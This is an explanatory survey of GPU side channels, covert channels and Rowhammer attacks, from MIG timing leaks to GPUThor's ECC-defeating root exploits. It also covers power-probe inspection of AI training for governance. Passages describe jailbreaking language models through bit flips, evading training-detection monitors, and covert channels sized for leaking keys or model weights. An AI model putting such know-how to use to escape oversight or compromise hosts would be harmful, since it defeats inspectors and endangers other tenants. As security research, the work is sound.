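MIG gives each instance its own banks in the second-level cache, so one instance cannot push out another's data. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on an NVIDIA H100 but found a leak that doesn't depend on pushing data out. A memory barrier makes earlier memory accesses finish before later ones start, and on the H100 a barrier in one instance slightly delayed certain reads in another. The GPU issues barriers whenever a program launches work on it. A language model launches thousands of small GPU programs for each reply, with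 timing that depends on the model.

An unprivileged spy in a neighbouring instance recorded this rhythm for three seconds at a time. From these recordings, a classifier identified which of 20 language models was running with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications) of 94 per cent. For one model with 1.3 billion parameters and replies of 30 to 100 tokens, the length of the generating phase revealed the exact number of output tokens 97.4 per cent of the time. The attack assumes that the victim handles one request at a time. Gu and colleagues consider this common on MIG instances because larger services tend to need whole GPUs. The side channel failed on the older Ampere GPUs because launching work on them doesn't issue barriers, but the covert channel still worked.

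MIG also left one part of the memory system undivided. A translation lookaside buffer (TLB) holds recently used page-table entries so that the GPU doesn't have to fetch them from memory each time. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, found that all MIG instances on NVIDIA's A30 and A100 share the last level of this buffer. They opened several accounts with a commercial cloud provider, obtained instances on the same A100, and sent data from one to another at 31 kilobits per second with about 0.2 per cent errors. Neither the sender nor the receiver had special privileges. When the sender's instance was also training an image classifier, the rate fell only to 25 kilobits per second. In a separate test on an A30, a passive spy correctly distinguished six machine learning frameworks every time by how they used the buffer during startup.

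The signal was this clean because ordinary programs seldom need the shared level. CUDA programs normally use 2 MB pages, and with these the unshared levels cover up to 64 GB. With 64 KB pages, the same number of entries would cover only about 2 GB. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) examines these smaller pages and finds that tenants slow one another down by competing for the shared level. Its redesign of the buffer improved performance by 30.2 per cent on average, so providers have a reason to care about this flaw even if no customer is spying.

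Separate virtual machines don't remove the problem either. In 2026, Jin, Guo and Zhang presented a version of Prime+Probe that works on the TLBs of virtualised NVIDIA GPUs. They used it to reveal hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2 and to identify the web pages people were visiting on virtual desktops.

### Links between GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs at once, and in NVIDIA servers the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, a fast connection that bypasses the CPU. Two transfers on the same link slow each other down, so a spy program on one GPU can detect another user's transfers by timing its own. GPUs also keep performance counters to help programmers tune their software. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) found that some of these counters add up all the traffic on a link, including other users'.

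Researchers tested a server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. Using timing alone, they built a covert channel that carried 70.59 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.78 per cent. By reading performance counters, a spy program in the same virtual machine as the victim recognised 18 scientific and machine learning applications with an F1 score of up to 97.78 per cent.

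The attack also worked between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud, each with its own GPUs. The link between those GPUs was supposedly unused, yet the counters still registered the victim's activity. The attacker identified which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score above 88 per cent. NVIDIA had already released a driver that can restrict access to the counters, but cloud customers choose the driver in their own virtual machines, so the attacker bypassed the restriction by installing an older one.

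Both GPU models are old, and the researchers left later generations of NVLink for future work. Newer links are also much faster, which makes it harder for a spy to create enough contention to measure.

### The PCIe link and host memory

Tenants who rent separate GPUs with no NVLink between them still share the host. Each GPU reaches host memory through PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, and PCIe traffic can reveal a neighbour's activity. Researchers built an earlier cross-GPU channel from congestion in a PCIe switch. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a channel at the next step on the path to host memory, the memory controller, which handles the CPU's traffic to its memory chips.

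The spy uses its GPU to repeatedly read its own buffer in host memory and times each read. When a victim on another GPU writes to host memory, the spy's reads take slightly longer. The slowdown depends less on how much data the victim moves than on how many different pages it accesses. At the same transfer rate, the spy could barely detect a victim that kept reusing a small region but easily detected one that wrote across a large region.

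The likely cause is the IOMMU, the hardware that confines each device's DMA. To translate addresses for a large region, it repeatedly fetches page-table entries from host memory, and those fetches compete with the spy's reads. The signal disappeared when Song and colleagues switched off the IOMMU on their workstation, which had two RTX 6000 Ada GPUs, and returned when they switched it back on. Leaving the IOMMU off would be a poor defense, since unrestricted DMA is far worse than a timing leak.

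On a two-socket server with newer Blackwell GPUs, two cooperating programs sent 512 bits at 20 bits per second without errors. The passive attacks targeted language models that the researchers had configured to keep part of their data in host memory. The spy estimated each reply's length from how long the contention lasted, and its estimates ranked the replies by length almost exactly (rank correlation 0.99).

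That figure counts only the runs in which the spy could tell where one request ended and the next began, which was six of nine across the three larger models. The researchers had also fixed the reply lengths in advance. When the model could stop by itself, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

The length of a response can also reveal something about its meaning. Some models refuse forbidden requests in a sentence or two and answer other requests at length, so a short burst of activity suggests a refusal. On a small Qwen model, the spy distinguished refusals from answers with a balanced accuracy of 95.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a larger Qwen model, two of three runs worked, with balanced accuracies of 65 and 82 per cent. The method failed on a Mistral model that rarely refused anything.

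The attack also failed against vLLM with LMCache, which is widely used software for serving language models. This software moves its key-value cache to host memory in short bursts. Song and colleagues tried four ways to cause a leak, and detection stayed at chance each time. For now, the risk is mainly to operators who keep part of a model in host memory and stream data to the host continuously.

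### PAGE404: when pages move between CPU and GPU

NVIDIA's GH200 Grace Hopper chip joins a 72-core CPU and a Hopper GPU. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly but reads its own faster. The hardware therefore counts how often the GPU accesses each region of CPU memory. When a count reaches a threshold, the GPU interrupts the CPU, and NVIDIA's kernel driver moves the heavily used page into GPU memory.

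*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) showed that both the counters and the driver leak information between tenants. In the tests, the attacker had no administrator rights, and each tenant had its own container and MIG instance, though the containers shared one kernel driver. The researchers treat separate containers and MIG instances as the strongest separation available to tenants who share the chip, because NVIDIA doesn't offer vGPU on Arm processors such as this one.

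The counters leak information because there are only a few hundred of them and MIG doesn't divide them. If a sender accesses enough pages, the GPU reassigns one of the receiver's counters to the sender. The receiver's page, which was about to move, then stays where it is, which the receiver reads as a 1. This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5 per cent error rate, or 15,500 with an error rate of about 5 per cent when the sender and receiver used two groups of counters in parallel.

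The driver leaks information because it handles tasks in order, whichever tenant they belong to. If it is handling a neighbour's memory request, the spy's page takes longer to move. A covert channel built on this delay reached 8,100 bits per second with 4 per cent errors. However, the sender could not control the amount of contention precisely, and the message got through in only about half the runs.

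The same delay also works as a side channel, with no help from the victim. A spy that kept triggering page moves could tell which of 20 language models its neighbour was running, with up to 94 per cent accuracy. Most of these models had around a billion parameters or fewer. When the researchers trained the classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another provider's, with different software versions, accuracy fell to 72 per cent. Random guessing would score 5 per cent, so an attacker could train the classifier on a rented machine and still identify models on another provider's hardware far more often than chance.

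Once the spy has identified the model, it can estimate how much text the model processed. Each output token adds a step, so longer replies finish later, and the driver's clean-up work at the end leaves a recognisable pattern. Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested this with 20 short prompts on Google's Gemma 3 1B. The estimates were off by an average of 4.6 tokens, for prompts and replies that together totalled 23 to 146 tokens. This too assumes that the server handles one request at a time. A busy server that processes many users' requests together would make the end of each reply harder to detect.

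The spy could even identify programs that ran only on the CPU. It was 89 per cent accurate at telling which of 25 standard benchmarks a neighbour was running. The researchers attribute this to a lock that the driver needs before it can read a process's memory map. Linux gives each process its own such lock, so the explanation seems incomplete when the spy and its neighbour are separate tenants, though the measurements don't depend on that explanation.

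NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue. It called the leak coarse-grained and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues respond that the attack doesn't require tenants to share the physical link. "Coarse-grained" fairly describes the passive attacks, which reveal a model's name and an approximate length, but not the covert channels, which carry exact data.

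### How much a channel can carry

A channel's raw speed overstates what an attacker gets, because some of the bits have to go towards correcting errors. Gu and colleagues use the standard formula for a binary symmetric channel, in which every bit has the same probability *e* of flipping:

*C = R × (1 − H(e))*, where *H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)*

Here *R* is the raw rate and *C* is the capacity, the highest rate at which error-free data could get through. For the driver channel in *PAGE404*, with a raw rate of 8,100 bits per second and an *e* of 0.04, *H(e)* is 0.242, so the capacity is 8,100 × 0.758, or about 6,100 bits per second.

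At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about 0.04 seconds. Sending a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, or 1.12 trillion bits, would take nearly six years. The same calculation gives the following times for the other covert channels.

| Shared resource | Capacity, bits per second | 256-bit key | 70 billion 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, older GPUs (*NVBleed*) | 51,000 | 0.005 seconds | 8 months |
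| Last-level TLB, A100 (*TunneLs for Bootlegging*) | 31,000 | 0.008 seconds | 14 months |
| Page-migration counters, GH200, two groups | 11,000 | 0.02 seconds | 3 years |
| Page-migration delay, GH200 | 6,100 | 0.04 seconds | 6 years |
| Memory barriers, H100 | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 23 years |
| Host memory controller | 20 | 13 seconds | 1,800 years |

These times are optimistic for the attacker. The error rate in *PAGE404* includes lost and duplicated bits, which are harder to correct than flipped ones, so the true capacity is probably lower. A channel that fails in half its runs also needs retries. However, an attacker could save time by running several channels at once or by first compressing the weights to 4 bits each. Compression would cut every time in the last column by three quarters.

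Keys, prompts and replies are all at risk. Even the slowest channel in the table leaks a key in seconds, and the *PAGE404* driver channel could send a 3,000-character reply, or about 24,000 bits, in four seconds. The weights of a large model are much safer, but a customer who has fine-tuned a public model may have only a small set of added weights to protect. The same channel could send 20 million 16-bit weights in about 15 hours.

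The attacker must already have a program inside the victim's workload for any of this to work. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on the TLB, give the example of malicious code hidden in a machine learning framework. If that code can reach the internet, it doesn't need a covert channel. The table therefore matters most to operators who have cut their workloads off from the network and rely on hardware partitions to contain any malicious code inside.

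Passive side channels need no such foothold, but across MIG boundaries they have mostly revealed facts about a workload, such as which model is running and how long its reply is, rather than its contents. Between separate GPUs, Song and colleagues' spy could sometimes also detect whether the model had refused. Such facts can still help an attacker. If a system routes different questions to different models, a spy that identifies the model learns something about the question. Gu and colleagues also point out that prompt and reply lengths together suggest the type of task. A summary, for example, has a long input and a short output. Older attacks between tenants sharing a GPU without MIG revealed more, and Song and colleagues cite one that recovered cryptographic keys from the timing of GPU memory accesses.

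### What the defences cost

Partitioning removes a side channel at its source, but only in the components that the designers thought to divide. MIG does not isolate the last-level TLB, the effects of memory barriers, or the page-migration counters. Dividing the TLB or the counters would require new hardware, and a busy tenant could not use entries reserved for an idle one.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also recommend isolating the driver's performance for each tenant. A vGPU gives each tenant its own driver, but the host's vGPU manager still serves all of them, and the researchers suspect the delays might reappear there. They cite *MIGraine*, which found leaks through page faults between MIG instances even when each one was a separate vGPU. So even when a vGPU has its own MIG instance, the guarantees cover memory and failures much better than timing.

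Adding noise works on existing hardware. Zhang and colleagues reserved one small MIG instance for a program that monitors the shared TLB and floods it when activity looks unusual. This disrupted the covert channel without slowing another tenant's training job, which took about 79 minutes either way. The provider can't rent out the reserved instance, and the constant monitoring uses power. Programs that use small pages might also set off false alarms, since they need the shared TLB more often.

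A victim can also hide its own signal. In Song and colleagues' tests, when every workload touched the same 256 MiB of host memory, an attacker who knew about the defence could only guess. With a 64 MiB region, the attacker was still right about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers have not measured how the extra memory traffic affects performance on a production server. Gu and colleagues suggest countering the barrier attack by merging small GPU programs into fewer, longer ones, which leaves the spy less to observe. That would take a lot of engineering, particularly where the small programs belong to NVIDIA's closed libraries.

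Nearly every attack here reads a clock on the GPU, so one possible defense is to make the clocks coarser, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for NVLink. This would inconvenience programmers who use the same clocks to find slow code, and a spy could recover some of the lost precision by averaging many measurements. Some attacks also need no timer. In *Memory DisOrder*, Siddens, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a side channel from the order in which memory operations take effect. Processors rearrange these operations to save time, and activity elsewhere on the machine changes how often they do so.

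*Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) proposes detecting attacks by watching traffic on NVLink and in the GPU's memory for suspicious patterns. It also proposes grouping normal transfers into larger blocks so that an attack stands out. On a GPU divided by MIG, the monitor has to run on the host, because performance counters inside one instance don't show what another instance is doing.

The remaining option is to give each tenant its own GPU. This avoids every channel inside the GPU, but Song and colleagues' attack crosses between separate GPUs when the spy and victim share a memory controller. A victim on the same controller slowed the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while one on the other controller slowed them by only 0.3. Keeping distrustful tenants on separate controllers therefore works very well, but their server had only two sockets to divide its six GPUs between. A provider following this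 rule could have rented it to at most two tenants who distrust each other, even if each needed only a small part of the server.

NVIDIA has not treated these leaks with much urgency. It opened an internal ticket after learning of the TLB flaw in October 2022, but Zhang and colleagues had heard nothing further when they published their paper a year later. For the barrier attack, it asked for a three-month embargo in July 2025 and lifted it that October. Its reply to *PAGE404* was the most dismissive. The company does restrict performance counters. Most customers would probably prefer a faster GPU to one that leaks nothing through timing, but those with secrets to protect are safer assuming that MIG does not hide the timing of their work.

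### Power draw, for spies and inspectors

A chip draws more current when more of its circuits are switching, so its power use and magnetic field vary with the computation, even when software partitions separate tenants. Measuring these variations usually requires physical access, though some systems let software read power figures, and power-saving features can turn differences in power use into differences in timing. In *GateBleed*, Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues (2025) exploited power gating, in which an AI accelerator switches off idle circuits and needs time to turn them back on. They inferred from timing alone whether particular data had been in a model's training set, and which of its internal sub-networks a model had used for an input.

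An inspector can use the same emissions to check what a data centre's GPUs are doing without relying on the operator's word. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would limit large training runs, and enforcing those limits would require such checks. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 open-weight language models, in training and in ordinary use (inference), and 25 workloads unrelated to AI.

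The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. Training is recognisable mainly by the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's weights. This step depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so power use dips while it runs.

The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, as a dishonest operator might. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught at least 99 per cent of the training runs for three of the four. The fourth disguise trained only a small set of added weights, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and scattered the updates among long stretches of real inference. The classifier caught 48 to 88 per cent of these runs, and at least 98 per cent once the researchers added a rule that detects the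 brief dip in power. The disguises cut training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent. A company that wanted to hide its work from a spy with a probe might have to accept a similar slowdown.

GPUs also report their own power use, temperature and clock speed, so collecting these readings needs no extra equipment. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used them in a 2026 study, *Detecting Hidden ML Training with Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, with which Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results. The study's method averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy across 20 kinds of disguise, but only 42.6 per cent on the hardest, again a diluted form of LoRA. The larger weakness is that the operator's own software reads the figures and could replace them with ones recorded from an innocent workload.

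An external probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard it, probably on site. The evidence for it also comes from a single GPU, so it doesn't show how well the probe would work on a cluster of thousands. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, but a large training run might go longer than five seconds between updates.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a different, remote approach. The inspector sends the GPU a series of computing puzzles and times the answers. A GPU that is secretly busy with other work answers late, for the same reason that a spy's memory reads slow down when a neighbour is active. Other tests check whether data is in the GPU's own memory. The paper presents the results as indicators of use, not proof. The puzzles also use power and computing time.

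A probe that lets an inspector tell whether a GPU is training might also expose the operator's model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered a model's structure and weights from physical emissions. Recording less detail could reduce the risk. Their classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate from 10 million measurements per second to about 39,000, because most of the signal it uses lies at low frequencies.

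## Memory faults that cross from GPU to CPU

Page tables keep tenants apart only while the tables are correct. An NVIDIA GPU stores them in the same memory chips as the tenants' data, and those chips have a physical weakness that lets a program change bits it isn't allowed to write. In July 2025, researchers used this weakness to ruin another user's model. By August 2026, researchers had used it to take over the host computer, even with the GPU's error correction switched on.

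### Rowhammer and the refresh defence

Dynamic memory (DRAM), used in servers and on graphics cards, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to regularly rewrite, or refresh, every cell. GDDR6, a type of DRAM common on graphics cards, refreshes each row of cells every 32 milliseconds. Rows are grouped into banks. To read any cell, the chip must activate its whole row, and each activation drains a little charge from the rows beside it.

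If a program activates one row of memory often enough between refreshes, bits in the neighbouring rows flip. This is Rowhammer, which researchers first described in CPU memory in 2014. On the GPUs discussed here, it takes more than ten thousand activations. The attacking program reads only its own rows, so the page tables allow every access. The same weak cells tend to flip repeatedly, so an attacker can look for them in its own memory first, then arrange for valuable data to be stored there.

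Memory makers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip tracks rows that programs activate often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. The chip can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers also activate many decoy rows until it stops tracking the row they are using to flip bits. Activating the decoys leaves less time to activate that row, which limits how many bits flip.

Attackers faced extra obstacles on GPUs. Memory accesses take up to four times as long as on a CPU, GDDR6 refreshes its rows more often than ordinary server memory does, and NVIDIA doesn't publish which addresses belong to which row.

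### Error correction, worked through on eight bits

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that it uses to detect whether other bits have flipped. The eight-bit extended Hamming code, which has four data bits and four check bits, is an example small enough to work through by hand.

Number the positions from 1 to 8. The data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the other four hold check bits. The encoder chooses the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

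- check 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- the overall check: all eight positions

For the data 1011, the stored word is 01100110. When the memory reads a word back, it repeats the checks. If the overall check fails, the number of flips must be odd, so the decoder treats the error as a single flip. It adds the numbers of the other failed checks to find the position (a total of 0 means position 8). If the overall check passes but another fails, at least two bits have flipped, and the decoder can only report an error.

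| Flipped positions | Word read | Failed checks | What the decoder does | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | Nothing | 1011 |
| 6 | 01100010 | 2, 4, overall | Flips position 6 back | 1011 |
| 6 and 7 | 01100000 | 1 | Reports an error | None |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 01000000 | 2, overall | Flips position 2 | 0000 |

In the last row, three flips look exactly like a single flip in position 2. The decoder flips the bit in that position, which was correct, and so adds a fourth error. The result passes every check, and the program receives 0000 instead of 1011 with no warning.

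The ECC on NVIDIA's workstation cards belongs to the same family, which corrects one flip in a block and detects two. NVIDIA doesn't disclose the details, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred from the errors they caused that one check byte protects each 16 bytes of data. A code with that layout can't detect every double flip, because eight check bits can guarantee this only for blocks of up to 128 bits, including the check bits, and 16 bytes of data plus a check byte make 136. Either the layout differs or a few double flips can be mistaken for single ones, though the team reported no such cases.

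### GPUHammer: one flip in a model

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 and ECC turned off. They used timing to work out which addresses shared a bank, and ran many GPU threads at once to make up for the slow memory. They found eight bit flips in four banks.

Eight flips among billions of bits would usually do no harm, so the team had to place a victim's data on a weak memory cell. They did this with an image classifier's weights, on a card that two users shared by taking turns. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number with a five-bit exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. One such flip cut a classifier's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and all five classifiers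 tested fell below 1 per cent.

An operator would probably notice a model that had stopped working, so subtler damage may be worse. The GPUThor paper cites *PrisonBreak*, in which Coalson and colleagues used at most 25 targeted bit flips to jailbreak language models, so that they answered requests they should refuse.

GPUHammer affected only the GPU's own memory, so the IOMMU, which limits a device's access to host memory, could not stop it. ECC would have corrected all eight bit flips. NVIDIA's security notice of July 2025, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), recorded the researchers' finding that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem." Enabling ECC was sound advice against the attacks known at the time.

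### From one flip to control of GPU memory

In early April 2026, three teams announced attacks that flip bits in page tables instead of weights. They called them GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach.

A page-table entry contains a page-frame number, which gives the physical address where a page begins, in units of 4 KB. Counting from 0, bit 9 of that number represents 2⁹ = 512 units, or 2 MB. If bit 9 flips, the program's virtual address stays the same but maps to physical memory 2 MB away. A flip in bit 12 would shift the mapping by 16 MB.

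If this happens to an entry in the attacker's own page table, the new location will usually hold something useless, such as an empty page. But if the attacker has arranged for another of its page tables to be there, its program can write to that table as if it were ordinary data. The program can put any page-frame number in an entry, and the GPU's memory unit, working correctly, will translate the corresponding address to that page, which the program can then read or write. It needs no further flips, because it can edit the table as often as it wants.

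The hard part was getting page tables into the right places. NVIDIA's driver first puts them in a separate area of memory, well away from users' data. Once that area is full, it places new tables in the same pool of memory as the data. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found a way to fill the separate area without using much memory, and a timing signal that showed when the driver created a new table. By controlling which piece of memory was free at that moment, they controlled where the table went.

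The attack ran on an RTX A6000 with ECC off and the IOMMU on. Hammering six memory banks produced 34 bit flips, nine of them at useful positions in a page-table entry. Finding each useful flip took about three hours on average, but an attacker needs only one and can look for it in advance. The takeover then took less than 20 seconds.

A GPU's page tables form a tree, in which directories point to the tables that point to the data. GDDRHammer corrupts an entry in a last-level table. GeForge works one level higher. According to Wan's *GeForge* slides, the attack changes a directory entry so that it points to a fake page table, which the attacker has already written as ordinary data. The Hacker News reports that both teams said the result was the same.

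Any of these attacks lets one tenant read and change everything in the GPU's memory, including other tenants' models. The attacker must still act quickly to read data that stays there only briefly. In GPUBreach, the attacker recovered an encryption library's short-lived secret keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

GPUBreach works on cards shared by time-slicing or through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. It doesn't work where several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, because it relies on unified virtual memory, which NVIDIA disables there. Lin and colleagues list its effect on Multi-Instance GPU and on confidential computing as unknown.

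### Into the host's memory

An attacker who can edit a GPU page-table entry can change the field that determines whether an access goes to GPU memory or host memory. If the IOMMU is off, the GPU can then read and write any part of the host's memory, including the kernel's.

GDDRHammer and GeForge can compromise the host CPU when the IOMMU is disabled, while GPUBreach doesn't need it to be off. News reports differ on how far GDDRHammer gets. The Hacker News wrote that GPUBreach stood apart because it also enabled "full CPU privilege escalation," which suggests that GDDRHammer stopped short of this. But in a statement reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, GDDRHammer's co-author Andrew Kwong says that the attack can read and write all of the CPU's memory, "resulting in complete compromise of the machine." The GPUThor paper also lists both GDDRHammer and GeForge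 as privilege escalation with the IOMMU disabled.

Still, many machines meet that condition. Schneier says the IOMMU is disabled by default in BIOS settings, and the GPUThor paper says a disabled IOMMU is common on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. In a demonstration on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, GeForge opened a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights.

When the IOMMU is on, the GPU can access only the host memory it shares with the kernel driver, including the firmware's message queue. NVIDIA's driver code is written as if only trusted parts of the GPU, such as the firmware and the memory unit, can write to this shared memory. An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can also write to it from ordinary GPU code.

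In GPUBreach, the attacker overwrote a message before the GPU driver read it. Each message includes the number of queue entries it occupies, and the driver copies that many entries into a fixed-size buffer in kernel memory without checking that they fit. The attacker raised the number, so the copy ran past the end of the buffer and overwrote the data stored after it, including an address to which the driver later wrote a value. By choosing both the address and the value, the attacker made the driver change the kernel's record of who owned the attacker's process, which gave the process root privileges.

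The GPU wrote only to pages the IOMMU allowed it to write. The kernel driver made the forbidden write from the CPU, and the IOMMU doesn't check CPU writes. As with the page tables, the hardware enforced the rules correctly, but here the driver also relied on data that the rules didn't protect.

The researchers assumed that the attacker had already learned where the kernel's data was in memory, through one of several known side channels. The GPU needed a reset after the attack, though the rest of the machine stayed stable.

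The driver's weakness doesn't depend on Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues found it in driver versions from 545 to 580, and gained root access with two other GPUs, a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, by simulating the bit flips. Any other flaw that lets an attacker control the GPU's page tables might also give root access. An update can fix the driver but not the memory chips. The updated driver would need to copy each message to memory the GPU can't access and check every length and index before using it.

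The researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its security notice. Google paid the researchers a $600 bug bounty.

An attack on an APU, or on a phone chip with a built-in GPU, can be more direct because the CPU and GPU share the same memory chips. A GPU program can hammer rows next to the CPU's data and flip bits in that data. The page tables and the IOMMU can't stop this because the flips happen inside the memory. *Grand Pwning Unit*, a 2018 study by Frigo and colleagues, used the GPUs built into phones to flip bits this way.

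### GPUThor: enough flips to defeat ECC

All of these attacks failed if the owner enabled ECC, because they produced too few flips for two to fall in the same block. GPUThor, published in August 2026, produced far more flips. It came from the same University of Toronto team as GPUHammer and GPUBreach.

Earlier GPU attacks activated the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the victim. CPU attacks had long done better by activating the adjacent rows more often, but this had failed on GPUs because the memory system merges repeated requests for the same row. Lin and colleagues found a way to keep the requests separate. They also worked out how often the refresh defence runs, which is much less often than earlier studies had assumed.

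GPUThor tested four workstation cards with GDDR6: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, each card's four tested banks yielded between about 18,000 and 94,000 bit flips. On the A6000, GPUThor found 57,247 flips, compared with 22 for the GPUHammer method. The A5000 had the highest rate, at about 377,000 flips per gigabyte, not far below the 550,000 that researchers had reached in CPU memory. The time needed to take over the A6000's memory fully, including the search for a useful flip, fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

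With ECC still off, the team counted 387 cases of two bit flips within 16 bytes and two cases of three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

The researchers could turn on ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three GPUs from a provider that didn't offer the option. With ECC on, hammering four banks caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct. It also caused one silent error, in which ECC miscorrected three bit flips and produced wrong data, as in the last row of the eight-bit example.

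A detected error stops every program on the card and leaves the GPU unusable until it is reset. The attack caused about one such error an hour. The Hacker News reported one every two hours on average, but that figure came from a single memory bank. If a cloud server takes about 20 minutes to recover each time, the researchers estimate that it would be out of service for 22.7 per cent of the day. The card also marks itself as defective after nine such errors in one bank. This happened to the A6000 within 18 hours, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to claim a free replacement.

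The GPUThor paper also describes two successful ways of taking over the host with ECC on, but only on the A6000. Two news articles reported this incorrectly. Root (2026), writing for the security company Kaspersky in an article also called *GPUThor*, said that the researchers had been unable to demonstrate code execution and only claimed that it was possible. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack gained root on all four cards with ECC enabled.

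The silent error was the most useful to the attacker. ECC reported nothing unusual, so the attacker's program kept running with a corrupted page table. The program then gained root through the driver weakness that GPUBreach had used, even though the IOMMU was on.

The detected errors also led to root, but only with the IOMMU off. After the GPU detects an error, programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted data, including page-table entries. With direct access to host memory, the attacker needed less than 1 millisecond to change its own user rights, and it kept the new rights after the GPU crashed. The route through the driver took longer and was hard to finish within the 10 milliseconds. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 had flips in positions suitable for this attack.

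Both takeovers required a search of about four days to find suitable bits without triggering an error that would make the card retire the affected row. The final stage took less than two minutes. The team assumed that the attacker was the GPU's only user, which made the placement of data easier to predict.

The table compares the five attacks. All the cards have GDDR6 memory.

| Attack | Card | ECC | IOMMU | Flips or errors found | Access gained |
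|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Not relevant | 8 flips in 4 banks | Damage to another user's model |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | About 95 flips per bank | All GPU and host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and A6000 | Off or absent | Off | 1,171 flips on the 3060, 202 on the A6000 | All GPU and host memory; root shown on the 3060 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | 34 flips in 6 banks | All GPU memory, then root |
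| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Off | On | About 18,000 to 94,000 flips in 4 banks of each card | All GPU memory |
| GPUThor, silent error | RTX A6000 | On | On | 1 error in 4 banks | Root |
| GPUThor, detected errors | RTX A6000 | On | Off | 94 errors in 4 banks | Root, then a GPU crash |

The total flip counts are hard to compare directly because the teams hammered different amounts of memory. GeForge reports 202 flips on the A6000 and GPUBreach reports 34, but GPUBreach's rate is higher, at 5.6 flips per bank compared with 2.2 for GeForge.

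### Which cards are at risk

Nobody has yet shown Rowhammer flips on NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs, which use HBM, a different type of memory stacked next to the processor. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100 with HBM, and GPUThor found none on an A30. GPUThor also found none on newer workstation and server cards with GDDR6, such as the L4, or on cards with GDDR6X, a faster variant.

These failures are weaker evidence than the successes. The GPUThor team tested only 1 GB of memory on each of those cards, using patterns designed around the older cards' refresh defence. They write that the cards may need a more sophisticated attack or may not be vulnerable at all. HBM might not be immune, since their paper cites a study by Olgun and colleagues of Rowhammer in HBM2 chips.

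The H100's HBM and the GDDR7 in the newest consumer cards also have ECC inside the memory chips, which probably hides single flips but may not stop attacks that flip several bits at once. The GPUThor paper claims only that the A100 uses the same class of ECC, so a triple flip could cause a silent error there too. An attacker would first have to produce a triple flip, and so far nobody has reported even a single flip on that card. The Next Web repeated a broader claim, that GPUThor's privilege escalation could still work on the A100.

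Most of the evidence from successful tests comes from the A6000, and every result with ECC enabled comes from a single A6000 card. GPU memory is soldered to the card, so researchers can't test many chips by swapping modules as they do with CPUs. Cards can differ considerably. In the GPUThor results, the A5000 had about five times as many flips per gigabyte as the A4000. Another A6000 might be noticeably more or less vulnerable than the one the team hammered.

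### What ECC costs, and what else would help

ECC takes up 6.25 per cent of a card's memory, or 3 GB on an A6000, and can slow machine learning by up to 10 per cent. This overhead gives providers a reason to leave it off, and the GPUBreach team found two that did so by default on their A6000 and A4000 machines. The researchers told The Hacker News that they knew of no mitigation for desktop and laptop GPUs where ECC isn't available.

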